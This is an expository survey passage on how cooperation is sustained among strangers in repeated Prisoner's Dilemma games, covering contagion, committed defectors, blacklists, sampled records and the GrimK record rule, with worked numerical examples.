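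The main difference is that players in Clark and colleagues' multi-stage games may have to experiment to learn. Players who stay out of a deal in these games never learn how the other side would have treated them, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma sees the partner's move whichever move they make themselves. Clark and colleagues' players are Bayesians who choose the best policy for their whole lives, including any worthwhile experiments. Long lives alone therefore don't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because players must also care enough about the future to accept lower payoffs now in order to experiment. The model therefore has a discount factor δ in addition to γ, and both must approach 1.

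Learning can still leave everyone worse off than necessary. In one example, the first player can stay out, which gives both players 0, or enter cautiously or boldly. The first player always loses 1 by entering cautiously. Bold entry earns the first player 2 if the second player replies with L but loses 5 if the reply is R. For the second player, L is the better reply to bold entry and R to cautious entry. Pessimistic newcomers who want to find out how second players reply will enter cautiously, because they expect to lose less that way and will learn just as much. Second players then meet mostly cautious entrants and reply with R, so first players learn to stay out. Both players get 0, whereas bold entry answered by L would have given the first player 2 and the second player 1.

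### Contagious punishment

The proof that everyone defects depends on one player making no difference to the population. In a finite population, the effects of a defection can eventually reach the player who defected. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, used this to sustain cooperation among players who see only their own matches and cannot recognise anyone. Under the strategy, as described by Pei (2023) in *Lecture 16*, a player cooperates until one of their matches ends in anything other than mutual cooperation, then defects forever. Each victim of a defection creates more victims, so defection spreads like an infection, whereas under tit-for-tat players only pass it on.

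Take four players, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, who play example A. Alice defects on Bob in round 1 and gets 2. From then on, both of them defect. In round 2, they meet each other again with probability 1/3. They get 0, and Carol and Dave go on cooperating. With probability 2/3, Alice and Bob meet the other two instead. Each gets 2 once more, and from then on all four defect and get 0. If W is what Alice can expect from round 2 onwards, then

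W = (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·δW, so W = 4/(3−δ).

Defecting is therefore worth 2 + 4δ/(3−δ) to her, compared with 1/(1−δ) for cooperating. Cooperating is better if δ is at least about 0.69, whereas 0.50 was enough with a fixed partner. At δ = 0.9, defecting is worth about 3.7 and cooperating 10.

In a larger population, defection takes longer to spread back to the player who started it. Each defecting player can infect at most one other per round, so the number of infected players at most doubles, and the original defector keeps collecting 2 from nearly everyone until most players are infected. The table shows how patient players must be for contagion to work in example A. The figures for the larger populations assume the fastest possible spread, so players must actually be more patient than those figures show.

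| Players | Fewest rounds until everyone defects | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 | 10 | at least 0.925 |
| About a million | 20 | at least 0.964 |
| About a billion | 30 | at least 0.976 |

These requirements rise slowly, and very patient players could meet them even in a huge population. The harder problem is getting people to carry out the punishment. If Bob is the first victim in a population of a million, almost everyone he meets next will still be cooperating. By cooperating too, he could slow the collapse and benefit from other people's cooperation for longer. Kandori's result therefore requires l to be large, so that the risk of cooperating with someone already infected outweighs the benefit of delay. Pei points out that the l required becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

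Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed this requirement by making the punishment milder. In his version, everyone sees the same random number each round. If it is above a certain threshold, all players disregard the past and return to cooperation. Otherwise, infected players keep defecting. Ellison sets the chance of a reset so that a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when nobody is infected. A player who has seen a defection then prefers to defect, because defecting does less harm once an infection is under way, when some of the people this player would infect would have been infected by someone else anyway. In the four-player example with δ = 0.95, the chance of a reset is about 0.28 per round.

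Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation without the shared random number. They can, for example, divide the rounds into ten separate games, each played every tenth round, so that a defection in one game does not affect the other nine. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, quotes Ellison's description of the result, in which people might be "cheating on every third Friday but cooperating on all other days". With or without the random number, Ellison's strategies tolerate occasional mistakes, whereas under Kandori's strategy a single mistake eventually ends cooperation for good.

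### A few committed defectors

Some players may defect on purpose in every round, whether or not it benefits them. Amnesties do little against these committed defectors, who start a new infection in the next round. Ellison recognized this problem, writing that in large populations the assumption that everyone is rational may be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible".

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, studied populations in which each player has the same small, independent chance of being a committed defector, and players cannot tell whom they are facing when they choose. They proved that as the population grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium, not only those that rely on contagion, approaches the payoff from mutual defection. Patience doesn't help, and neither does letting everyone see every past move.

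Suppose there are n committed defectors, and Alice, who is rational, considers defecting in every round. The population would then look exactly as if Alice were one of n+1 committed defectors. Nobody knows the true number, and n+1 is almost as likely as n, so on average her deviation hardly changes how the others behave. Committed defectors therefore can't do much better than rational players, or the rational players would copy them. But everyone faces the same population, and in each round in which a rational player cooperates, a defector does better by a definite amount. The two payoffs can be close only if rational players hardly ever cooperate.

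The proof also gives a bound. Let Δ measure how much one extra defector changes the odds. With independent chances, Δ is simply the probability of the most likely number of committed defectors among the other players. If a large population has a small share of committed defectors, and m is the number expected, Δ is about 1/√(2πm). Converted to the payoffs used here, the bound limits the average payoff as follows:

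| Example | Highest possible average payoff | With 100 committed defectors expected | With 10,000 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4Δ | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| B | 20Δ | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| C | 9Δ | 0.36 | 0.036 |

Full cooperation would give an average payoff of 1. The upper bound on the average payoff depends on the expected number of committed defectors, not their share of the population, so in example A a hundred of them among a million players are enough to rule out an average above 0.16. The bound is much weaker in example B, where a hundred committed defectors still leave room for a good deal of cooperation. The equilibria that players could actually reach may be worse than these bounds.

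The result depends on players being unsure how many committed defectors there are. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st defector would be noticeable, and the theorem would give no useful bound. Such exact knowledge is implausible in a large population. The theorem also allows for players committed to other strategies, but its bound is then slightly looser because some of them may cooperate.

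Kosoy's infinite population is therefore a better guide to large finite ones than contagion would suggest. Her model assumes that one deviant leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model the deviant has some effect, but the others can't distinguish it from the effect of one more committed defector. Contagion is still possible in small groups, such as those used in experiments to test it. An early version of the bad-apples paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), suggests that communities could deliberately split into smaller groups, though they would give up some gains from trade.

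### Talk between partners

Punishing everyone for one person's defection does not work if there are always some defectors in the population. The alternative is to punish only the defectors, which requires players to at least recognise each other. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study a population in which everyone sees and remembers who their partners are, and each player again has a small chance of being a committed defector.

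Recognising people is enough to sustain cooperation if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then play grim trigger as if they were fixed partners. But among 1,000 players, Alice has only a 1 in 999 chance of meeting Bob in any round. In example A, even if both are certain to be rational, the threat of losing Bob's cooperation deters her from defecting only if δ is at least 0.999. With a million players, δ would have to be at least 0.999999.

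If players are less patient than this, strangers have to punish Alice for what she did to Bob, so they need to find out about it. If players can't talk, they can only pass this on by cooperating or defecting, which carries one bit of information per round. Keeping track of N people takes roughly N bits, and so roughly N rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this is too slow, and cooperation disappears, when N is very large compared with 1/(1−δ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead players care about.

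Letting partners talk before they choose their moves can make cooperation possible, even if talking doesn't affect their payoffs and nothing stops them from lying. Each player keeps a blacklist of people believed to have defected on a rational partner, and partners exchange lists when they meet. They defect on anyone on their list and cooperate with everyone else. The number of people who have heard about a defection roughly doubles each round at first, so the news reaches all N players in a small multiple of log₂N rounds. For a million players, log₂N is about 20. Cooperation is possible as long as players care about a future much longer than log N rounds. If their horizon is much shorter, talk can't help because too few people could hear of a defection in time.

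Contagion spreads as fast as a blacklist, but people learn from it only that somebody has defected, not who. A blacklist has to be long enough to name the defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, when pairs rarely meet, the number of different messages a player can send must grow exponentially with the population, which is about enough to report on a substantial fraction of its members by name.

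With simple blacklists, someone who punishes a defector may be listed too, but players can avoid this by listing only those who defect on a partner who cooperates. A more serious problem arises if a player discovers that nearly everyone is a committed defector. Cooperating with one of the few rational players left is then hardly worth it, since the two may never meet again and there are few others whose cooperation is worth keeping. This discovery is very unlikely, but its possibility can unravel the equilibrium, as players begin to wonder what others believe about the number of defectors. Cooperation with simple blacklists is therefore only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might gain slightly by deviating. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, in which players first establish through conversation that enough of them are rational. A player's reports about someone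 else don't affect that player's own later payoffs, so players have no reason to lie.

This relies on the fairly generous assumption that committed defectors are selfish but not malicious, and say whatever will get others to cooperate with them. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether cooperation would survive defectors who lied to do as much damage as possible.

In his later survey, Wolitzky concludes that large communities need personalised punishments and extensive communication to sustain cooperation, contrary to what the classic work on contagion suggested. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, show more generally that cooperation can survive committed defectors only if the other players can keep the defectors' payoffs below the population average. Rational players who recognise their partners can do this by cooperating with each other and defecting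 on known defectors. People who contribute voluntarily to a public good, such as clean air, cannot do it even if they can reward contributors with money, because those who pay nothing also enjoy the good and keep their money. The contributors would need to be able to fine those who don't pay.

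## Seeing a few of a stranger's past actions

Players who recognise each other can blacklist individual defectors. Strangers can do something similar if they see part of each other's past. With first-order information, which covers only the partner's own moves, cooperation is possible only in some games, and only if players punish neither too little nor too much.

### Punishing looks like cheating

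Alice can see that Bob defected on Carol, but not whether he did it only to punish her. If Alice punishes Bob by defecting, her own next partner will see only that she defected. If she cooperates with him, she also has to cooperate with players who defected for their own gain, because their records look just like his.

The simplest rule is tit-for-tat applied to strangers, under which a player cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round and otherwise defects. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made rules of this type well known in 1998 as "image scoring". Suppose everyone follows this rule in example A, and Alice, who cooperated last round, meets Bob. Bob will cooperate with her whatever he did last round, because he reacts only to her record. If she defects, she gains 1 now but loses 2 next round, because her next partner will defect instead of cooperating. She therefore compares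 1 with 2δ, whatever Bob's record. If δ is above 1/2, she prefers to cooperate even with a partner who has just defected. If δ is below 1/2, she prefers to defect on everyone. She is willing to follow the rule only when δ is exactly 1/2.

Players have a reason to punish if they also react to their own records. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, asked whether a large community can cooperate when players see only their partners' past moves. One rule he considered is to cooperate only if neither player has ever defected. Under this rule, a partner with a bad record will defect, so Alice gains l by defecting on him, while she gains g by defecting on a partner with a clean record. In both cases, she loses her own clean record, which is worth δ/(1−δ) to her. She is willing to follow the rule if δ/(1−δ) lies between g and l. In B, this means a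 δ between 1/3 and 2/3. More patient players can follow the rule by dividing the rounds into separate games, as in Ellison's version of contagion. With δ = 0.9 and five games played in turn, the discount factor from one round of a game to the next is about 0.59.

If g is at least l, as in A and C, no such range exists. Celiktemur's slides *Micro Theory Reading Group* (2011), which set out Takahashi's results, state more generally that when g is at least l, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in which players always strictly prefer the move they are supposed to make.

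The rule is also very fragile, because anyone who punishes permanently loses their own clean record. If one player in a thousand starts with a bad record, the share with bad records roughly doubles each round at first and reaches 64% after ten rounds.

### Takahashi's indifferent players

Takahashi's main result covers every Prisoner's Dilemma, including A and C. The punishment is just large enough to make players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever their own record and their partner's, so they need no strict reason to punish. They are then willing to cooperate with partners who have good records and to sometimes defect on those who don't.

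In example A, players need to see only the partner's last move. Everyone cooperates with a partner who cooperated last round, and defects with probability r on a partner who defected. If Alice defects, she gains 1 now. Her next partner is then more likely to defect by r, and a defection costs her 2 whether she cooperates or defects in that round. Her expected loss, discounted by one round, is 2δr. She is indifferent if this equals 1, so r = 1/(2δ):

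| δ | Chance of defecting on a partner who defected last round |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 63% |
| 0.95 | 53% |

More patient players need less punishment, because they care more about the next round. Below δ = 1/2, even certain punishment is too weak to deter defection. This threshold is the same as for grim trigger with a fixed partner and, unlike the threshold for contagion, does not rise with population size. Mistakes also die out. Each defection leads to r further defections on average, so at δ = 0.8 the number of defections after a burst of mistakes falls by three-eighths every round.

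In B and C, seeing only the last move is not enough. A partner is more likely to cooperate with Alice if her record is good, and in these games her gain from defecting depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate, so it depends on her record. But if future partners see only her latest move, what she loses later by defecting is the same whatever her record was. She therefore can't be indifferent between cooperating and defecting both when her record is good and when it is bad.

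Takahashi's solution uses the whole record. After each of Alice's moves, the chance that partners cooperate with her goes up or down by whatever amount keeps her indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In B with δ = 0.8, partners always cooperate with Alice if she has never defected. After one defection, the next partner cooperates with probability 0.875. This rises to 0.94 if she then cooperates and falls to 0.77 if she defects again. The construction works if δ is at least as large as both g/(1+g) and l/(1+l), a threshold of 1/2 in A and C and 2/3 in B.

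The three examples differ more after a shock. Celiktemur reports that if a sizeable group defects by mistake and everyone then returns to this strategy, cooperation recovers completely in defensive games and disappears in offensive ones. When g = l, cooperation stays at the level it fell to.

A more basic weakness is that players have no positive reason to follow the equilibrium. In *Community enforcement with observation costs*, Awaya (2014) pointed out that the equilibrium fails if looking at a partner's record costs anything. Alice earns the same whether she cooperates or defects, so knowing Bob's record can't raise her payoff, and she won't pay to see it. If nobody looks at records, nobody punishes defectors, and each player does better by defecting. Awaya constructed another equilibrium that survives a very small cost, but it relies on players talking to each other.

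Equilibria built on this kind of indifference are called belief-free, because players needn't form beliefs about what the others have seen. They appear in many other repeated games and are fragile there too. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* (2017) shows that essentially none of them is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to drive out any small group that adopts a different strategy. An experiment in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) suggests that letting people see a partner's past play may not be enough to raise cooperation.

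### Adding a few committed agents

Heller and Mohlin tested such equilibria by adding a few committed agents to an infinite population. Each player sees a random sample of k moves from the partner's entire past. A player's strategy may depend only on the number of defections in the sample, not on the date or the player's own history.

The model has no first round, since traders today don't base their behaviour on the first trade ever made. Heller and Mohlin look for steady states, in which people react to the samples with moves that produce the same samples again. One strategy can have several steady states. If everyone sees three moves and copies the majority, universal cooperation, universal defection and an even mixture of the two are all steady states.

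A small share ε of the population consists of committed agents. At least one of their strategies cooperates with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 after every possible sample, so every possible sample occurs. The other players, called normal agents, are perfectly patient and maximise their average payoff per round. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria as ε shrinks to zero. Permanent defection is a perfect equilibrium for every sample size k, and the question is whether there are any others.

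Even a tiny share of committed agents breaks Takahashi's equilibrium unless g = l. Without them, Alice can't use Bob's record to predict what he will do to her, because that depends only on her own record. If some agents are committed, a bad record makes it more likely that Bob is someone who often defects. This matters even if committed agents are very rare, because bad records are also rare when nearly everyone cooperates, and committed agents may account for many of them.

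Suppose that a partner with a clean sample cooperates 99% of the time and a partner with a bad sample 60% of the time. Alice's immediate gain from defecting is then:

| Example | On a partner with a clean sample | On a partner with a bad sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.515 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.995 | 0.8 |

Her future partners will see only that she defected, so defecting lowers her future payoff by the same amount in both columns. She can therefore be indifferent between cooperating and defecting in both cases only in A. In B, she has more reason to defect on the partner with the bad sample, as punishment requires, while in C she has more reason to defect on the partner with the clean one.

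### Why only defection survives in offensive games

In offensive games such as C, this bias destroys cooperation completely, however many moves players see. Heller and Mohlin assume only that the agents do not all defect at exactly the same rate, since the samples would otherwise contain no information. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a normal agent defects in a certain fraction of rounds. This fraction determines what future partners see, and it doesn't matter to them whom the agent defected on. In an offensive game, the agent therefore does best by defecting on the partners who are most likely to cooperate.
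2. All normal agents must defect equally often. One who defected more often would earn more directly, and other normal agents would treat that agent no worse, because they prefer to defect on likely cooperators.
3. Since normal agents all have the same defection rate, only committed agents can be unusually frequent defectors. A sample made up entirely of defections therefore marks the partner most likely to defect, and normal agents defect on that partner least.
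4. A player who always defects shows such a sample to everyone. This player gains directly in every round and receives at least as much cooperation as anyone else, so no strategy that ever cooperates can be a best reply.

Heller and Mohlin also analyse a more conventional model, in which play has a first round and players discount the future, see their partner's last k moves and may use any strategy. Full cooperation is still impossible in offensive games, but without the restriction on strategies, the proof no longer rules out partial cooperation. They conjecture that partial cooperation could survive if players are more likely to cooperate the more often they themselves have recently defected.

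### How cooperation survives in defensive games

In defensive games, full cooperation is possible if players see at least two moves. The strategy is essentially unique:

- With no defections in the sample, cooperate.
- With two or more, defect.
- With exactly one, defect with an average probability q that is strictly between 0 and 1.

It makes little difference whether each player randomises or a fraction q of the players always punishes a single defection while the rest never do.

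Some players must punish a single defection, because otherwise players would gain by defecting occasionally. Suppose that in B, with k = 2, nobody punished until they saw two defections. A player who defected in 1% of rounds would gain about 0.005 per round. Two defections would appear in only one sample in 10,000, and each such sample would reduce the player's payoff by at most 3, or 0.0003 per round on average.

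If everyone who saw a single defection responded by defecting, defections would multiply, because each one appears in the samples of k future partners on average. For defections to remain rare, the probability q that a partner who sees a single defection responds by defecting must be less than 1/k.

Whether punishing is worthwhile depends on how likely a partner whose sample contains one defection is to defect now. Call this probability μ. Defecting on such a partner gains μl + (1−μ)g immediately. It also leads kq future partners on average to defect instead of cooperating, and each of them costs the player l+1. Some players punish a single defection and others don't, so the gain and the cost must be equal:

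μl + (1−μ)g = kq(l+1), or q = [μl + (1−μ)g] / [k(l+1)].

With k = 2 in example B, this gives q = (0.5 + 1.5μ)/6. Whatever the committed agents do, μ is between 0 and 1, so q lies between 0.08 and 0.33. To find q exactly, suppose the committed agents toss a coin in every round, as Heller and Mohlin assume in an example with other payoffs.

A coin-tosser's sample of two moves contains one defection half the time and two a quarter of the time. Let d be the fraction of rounds in which a normal agent defects. A normal agent's sample then contains one defection with probability of about 2d. Normal agents defect either on coin-tossers or on other normal agents whose samples contain one defection, so

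d = ε(1/4 + q/2) + 2dq, which gives d = ε(1/4 + q/2)/(1−2q).

It follows that a fraction (1−2q)/2 of the players whose samples contain one defection are coin-tossers. Half of these will defect in the current round, while the normal agents almost certainly won't, so μ = (1−2q)/4. Together with the indifference condition, this gives q ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 0.19. About one normal agent in eight punishes a single defection. The incentives are then as follows:

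| Defections in a sample of two | Chance that the partner defects now | Gain from defecting | Future cost of defecting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Either |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.78 | Defect |

Punishment still looks like cheating, and about 63% of the players whose samples contain one defection are normal agents who were punishing someone. Players therefore usually forgive a single defection. Two defections are much stronger evidence that a player is a coin-tosser, because normal agents rarely defect. If 1% of the population are coin-tossers, normal agents defect in about 0.4% of rounds, and more than 99% of the players whose samples contain two defections are coin-tossers.

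The equilibrium is also fairly robust. Normal agents who punish a single defection earn more than those who don't if they make up less than 13% of normal agents, and less if they make up more than 13%, so a population in which successful strategies spread moves back towards 13%. Cooperation persists whatever strategies the committed agents follow, though q depends on those strategies, and it persists despite occasional mistakes in acting or observing. In the conventional model with discounting, a similar strategy supports full cooperation in B if δ is above 2/3.

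Awaya's objection is weaker here, because players now have a reason to look at the sample. But the benefit of looking is small. With 1% coin-tossers in B, a player who always cooperated without looking would lose only about 0.001 per round, so even a little effort could discourage people from looking.

Example A is again a borderline case. The gain from defecting is always 1, so with k = 2 the condition gives q = 1/4 whatever the committed agents do. Cooperation is a perfect equilibrium, but the future loss from defecting is also 1, so players are indifferent after every sample. Many other strategies then support cooperation equally well, and none is evolutionarily stable. The only evolutionarily stable outcome is permanent defection.

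Among strangers who see samples of each other's past moves, cooperation can survive in B but not in C, because a lone cooperator's large loss in B makes players willing to punish. This reverses the ranking for fixed partners who are unsure of each other's strategies, where the same large loss made cooperation hardest in B.

Permanent defection is still an equilibrium in B, so a population could remain stuck there. Heller and Mohlin show that if players could send slightly costly messages before each round, a few of them could use a new message to recognise each other and cooperate among themselves, which would undermine permanent defection. In defensive games with k of at least two, cooperation would then be the only stable outcome. In offensive games, neither cooperation nor defection would be fully stable, and the population would occasionally switch between them.

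### When players see only one move

When players see only one of a partner's past actions (k = 1), cooperation in defensive games also requires that g be at most 1, or strictly less than 1 in the formal result. Partners can no longer see two defections, so only a fraction q of normal partners punish a player who always defects. That player earns 1+g from each of the others, or (1+g)(1−q) on average, and this must not exceed the 1 that cooperators earn.

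Whether q is large enough depends on the committed agents. If they all defect on clean partners with the same probability β, cooperation can survive only if g is no greater than β. In B, g = 0.5, so coin-tossers, with β = 0.5, just meet this condition. A third of normal agents then punish, and permanent defection earns 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, exactly as much as cooperation. Permanent defection would earn 1.09 if the committed agents defected 30% of the time (q of about 0.28), and 0.89 if they defected 80% of the time (q of about 0.40). More frequent defection by the committed agents makes cooperation more stable here, because it gives normal agents more reason to punish a partner who has defected.

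### Seeing conflicts or both sides' moves

With information about a partner's past opponents, a player could tell punishment from cheating. Heller and Mohlin consider three kinds of such information, again for samples of at least two rounds.

Players may see only whether there was a conflict, meaning that at least one side defected. An outsider learns only this much when two traders complain about each other and nobody can tell who was at fault. If Bob cheats Carol, the conflict counts against both of them.

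Let R = kq be the average number of future partners who defect on a player because of one conflict. To deter cheating, R(l+1) must be at least g, so R must be at least g/(l+1). But each conflict goes on two players' records and so leads to 2R further defections. If 2R is more than 1, defections multiply until nearly all normal agents defect. Cooperation can therefore survive only if g/(l+1) < 1/2, or g < (l+1)/2. Heller and Mohlin call such games mild, and those with g > (l+1)/2 acute.

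B is mild and requires an R of at least 0.17. C is acute and requires at least 0.67, so each conflict would lead to at least 1.33 further defections. A is also exactly on this boundary, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Seeing conflicts can support cooperation better or worse than seeing the partner's own moves, depending on the game. If Bob is going to defect, the round will count as a conflict whatever Alice does, so defecting against him doesn't make her record any worse. This gives her a reason to punish likely defectors even in offensive games. With g = 0.5 and l = 0.3, for example, cooperation can survive if players see conflicts but not if they see only the partner's own moves. With g = 2 and l = 2.5, the reverse is true.

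Players may instead see both sides' moves in each sampled round. The condition for cooperation is the same as when they see conflicts, and cooperation again fails in acute games. Suppose committed agents defect only occasionally. Each time one defects on a cooperator, an average of R normal agents defect in response. Their partners are usually cooperating, so these punishments also look like unprovoked defections and lead to R² more, and so on. The total is R/(1−R) punishments for each original defection. In C, where R is at least 2/3, the total is at least two. A player who was the only one to defect in a past round is therefore a normal agent at least two times out of three.

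In acute games, a round in which both players defected is a worse sign than one in which only one did, because it usually involved a committed agent. A player's best reply is therefore to defect against anyone who has been in such a round. But then a player who defects against a defector expects to be punished every time, while one who defects against a cooperator expects it only some of the time. Punishing a defector becomes worse for a player than cheating a cooperator, and the incentives that supported cooperation disappear.

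Kandori had shown that cooperation is possible if every player carries a label that turns bad only when that player defects on someone with a good label. Heller and Mohlin's result suggests that, once there are a few committed agents, players can't generally work out such labels from samples of past rounds, even if they see both sides' moves.

### Showing only moves against cooperators

Cooperation can survive in every Prisoner's Dilemma if players see what their partner did when a past opponent cooperated, but see only the opponent's action when a past opponent defected.

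Defecting against a defector then doesn't count against a player. So whatever g and l are, Alice has more reason to defect the more likely Bob is to defect. If he defects, she gains l by defecting too, but if he cooperates, her defection is visible and may lead others to punish her.

This arrangement also limits the spread of defections. An unprovoked defection counts only against the player who committed it, while a conflict counts against both players, so an unprovoked defection leads to R further defections rather than 2R. Deterring defection requires R to be at least g/(l+1), and defections stay rare if R is below 1. Both conditions can hold because g is less than l+1 in every game considered here. Even in game C, R needs to be only about 0.67.

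The results for samples of at least two rounds are:

| What players see | Condition for full cooperation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's own moves | g < l | Possible, but not evolutionarily stable | Yes | No |
| Whether there was a conflict | g < (l+1)/2 | On the boundary | Yes | No |
| Both sides' moves | g < (l+1)/2 | On the boundary | Yes | No |
| The partner's moves against cooperators | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

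The results in the last two rows depend more on the committed agents than the results in the other rows do. If committed agents defect most of the time, normal agents recognise them and defect against them too. Rounds in which only one player defects then mostly involve two normal agents, so seeing such a round in an opponent's past is no longer a reason to expect a defection now, and cooperation fails. Heller and Mohlin's positive results for these two kinds of information therefore require committed agents who don't defect too often.

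Players who see both sides' moves have all the information in the last row and more, yet they can cooperate in fewer games. They would do better if everyone ignored how their partners had treated defectors. But no individual player wants to ignore that information, because it helps predict what the partner will do now.

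## Records that follow a player for life

When players see only random samples of each other's moves, neither knows what the other has seen. A lifelong record that both partners can read removes this uncertainty, so each can work out what the other will do. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study such records in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, using a population much like the one in Kosoy's mortal population game. Here too, γ is the chance of surviving to another round.

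A player's record is a count of defections that starts at 0 at birth and rises by 1 each time the player defects. It also rises by 1 with probability ε when the player cooperates, because players and record-keepers make mistakes. Partners see only each other's records.

Clark and colleagues look for steady states and require strict equilibria, in which every player strictly prefers the prescribed move to any other. A player who has to treat good and bad partners differently therefore gains at least a little from knowing which kind they have met, unlike Takahashi's players, who are indifferent between their moves.

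As in Takahashi's model, this requirement rules out cooperation in A and C if records reflect only a player's own moves. In a later paper, Clark and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose two players with the same record meet. They follow the same strategy, so both cooperate or both defect. If both cooperate, each must prefer cooperating with a cooperator to defecting on one. Defecting on a defector would gain them no more than defecting on a cooperator and would affect their record in the same way, so they would cooperate with defectors too. If both defect, the same reasoning shows they would also defect on cooperators. Every player therefore treats all partners alike, so a good record brings no benefit and everyone does better by defecting.

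### The GrimK rule

In defensive games such as B, a tolerant version of grim trigger can work. Clark and colleagues call it GrimK, where K is the number of entries that makes a record bad:

- A record is good as long as it has fewer than K entries.
- Two players with good records cooperate.
- In every other match, both players defect.

Entries never disappear, so a bad record stays bad for life. Punishing also adds an entry, so even a player who never cheats anyone will reach the limit of K entries after meeting enough partners with bad records.

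Let p be the cooperative share, which here is the share of players with good records. A good player avoids a new entry only by meeting another good player and having no mistake occur, which has probability (1−ε)p. The player therefore survives the round with an unchanged record with probability γ(1−ε)p, and with one more entry with probability γ[1 − (1−ε)p]. The record may stay unchanged for any number of rounds before the next entry, so the chance of living long enough to get that entry is

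β = γ[1 − (1−ε)p] / [1 − γ(1−ε)p].

A newborn lives to acquire a bad record with probability βᴷ. Someone who has just acquired one can expect to live as much longer as a newborn, so βᴷ is also the share of the population with bad records. In a steady state, then,

p = 1 − βᴷ.

Since β depends on p, this equation can have several solutions. In an example from Clark and colleagues with γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, only 25% of players have good records when K = 1, but the share can settle at 65%, 92% or 99% when K = 2. When few records are bad, good players rarely have to punish anyone, so few of them lose their own good records.

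### Why the share must lie between two bounds

For GrimK to be an equilibrium, players must be willing both to cooperate with good partners and to defect against bad ones. These conditions are easiest to see when lives are long and mistakes are rare. A good player then earns 1 with probability p in each round and gets a new entry with probability 1−p, so the player earns p/(1−p) on average between entries. A record stays good for K such stretches, and each extra entry uses up one of them.

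A player with K−1 entries would lose their good record with one more. If the next partner has a bad record, cooperating would lower the player's payoff by l but preserve the good record, which is worth p/(1−p). The player defects, as the rule requires, only if l is greater than p/(1−p), or equivalently, if p is less than l/(1+l).

A newborn has the opposite temptation, to defect on a good partner. Defecting gains g but removes the last stretch of the player's good standing. The newborn lives long enough to run out of stretches only with probability 1−p, so the expected loss is (1−p) · p/(1−p) = p. The newborn cooperates only if p is greater than g.

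All other good players are less tempted than these two, so GrimK requires only that g < p < l/(1+l). Clark and colleagues prove that, as γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, a suitable K can bring the share as close as desired to any value in this range. The largest possible share therefore approaches l/(1+l) if g is below that value and 0 if g is above it.

| Example | Lower bound, g | Upper bound, l/(1+l) | Largest share with good records |
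|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.67 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Even in B, if two-thirds of players have good records, two such players meet in only 44% of matches, and the average payoff is 0.44. Letting cooperation improve a record doesn't raise the maximum.

Shorter lives can allow a larger share. Players with less time left care less about protecting their records, so they are more willing to punish. The exact upper bound is l/(1+l) divided by γ(1−ε). In B, this is 85% when γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. Longer lives also require more tolerance. In B with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a share of 58% is an equilibrium with K = 37.

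### Convergence and mutants

Under GrimK, a population that starts with better records also has better records in every later round. A population therefore converges to the steady state with the highest share if all its records start clean, and to the one with the lowest share if they all start bad. With K = 2 in the example above, these shares are 99% and 65%.

But convergence to a steady state doesn't guarantee that players want to keep following the rule. Applying the exact conditions to B gives:

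| Share with good records | What a newborn saves by cooperating (must exceed g = 0.5) | What a player with one entry saves by cooperating (must be below l = 2) | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.61 | 1.03 | Yes |
| 92% | 0.73 | 2.57 | No |
| 99% | 0.41 | 3.40 | No |

A population that starts with clean records would approach 99%. At that level, newborns gain by cheating because they are unlikely ever to use up their allowed entries. The convergence theorem assumes that everyone keeps following GrimK, so it doesn't explain how self-interested players would reach the 65% equilibrium.

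Clark and colleagues also consider mutants who use a different K, including those who always defect (K = 0). Whenever g is below l/(1+l), some GrimK equilibria with shares close to the maximum survive a small enough group of these mutants. The steady state moves only slightly, and following the original rule remains strictly best. The theorem doesn't cover mutants with other kinds of strategies.

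### Full cooperation and supercooperators

More complicated strategies can do better than GrimK. In a later paper, Clark and colleagues ask when nearly everyone can cooperate, and require equilibria to be coordination-proof as well as strict. In a coordination-proof equilibrium, two partners never play one equilibrium of their match when another would be better for both, taking into account the effects on their records. For example, if two players are each willing to cooperate as long as the other does, they must cooperate. Without this condition, an equilibrium could rely on partners failing to make an agreement that both would want to keep.

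With slightly noisy records of players' own moves, nearly full cooperation is possible if g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². Otherwise, permanent defection is the only strict, coordination-proof equilibrium. B meets the condition, so its cooperative share can approach 100% instead of 67%.

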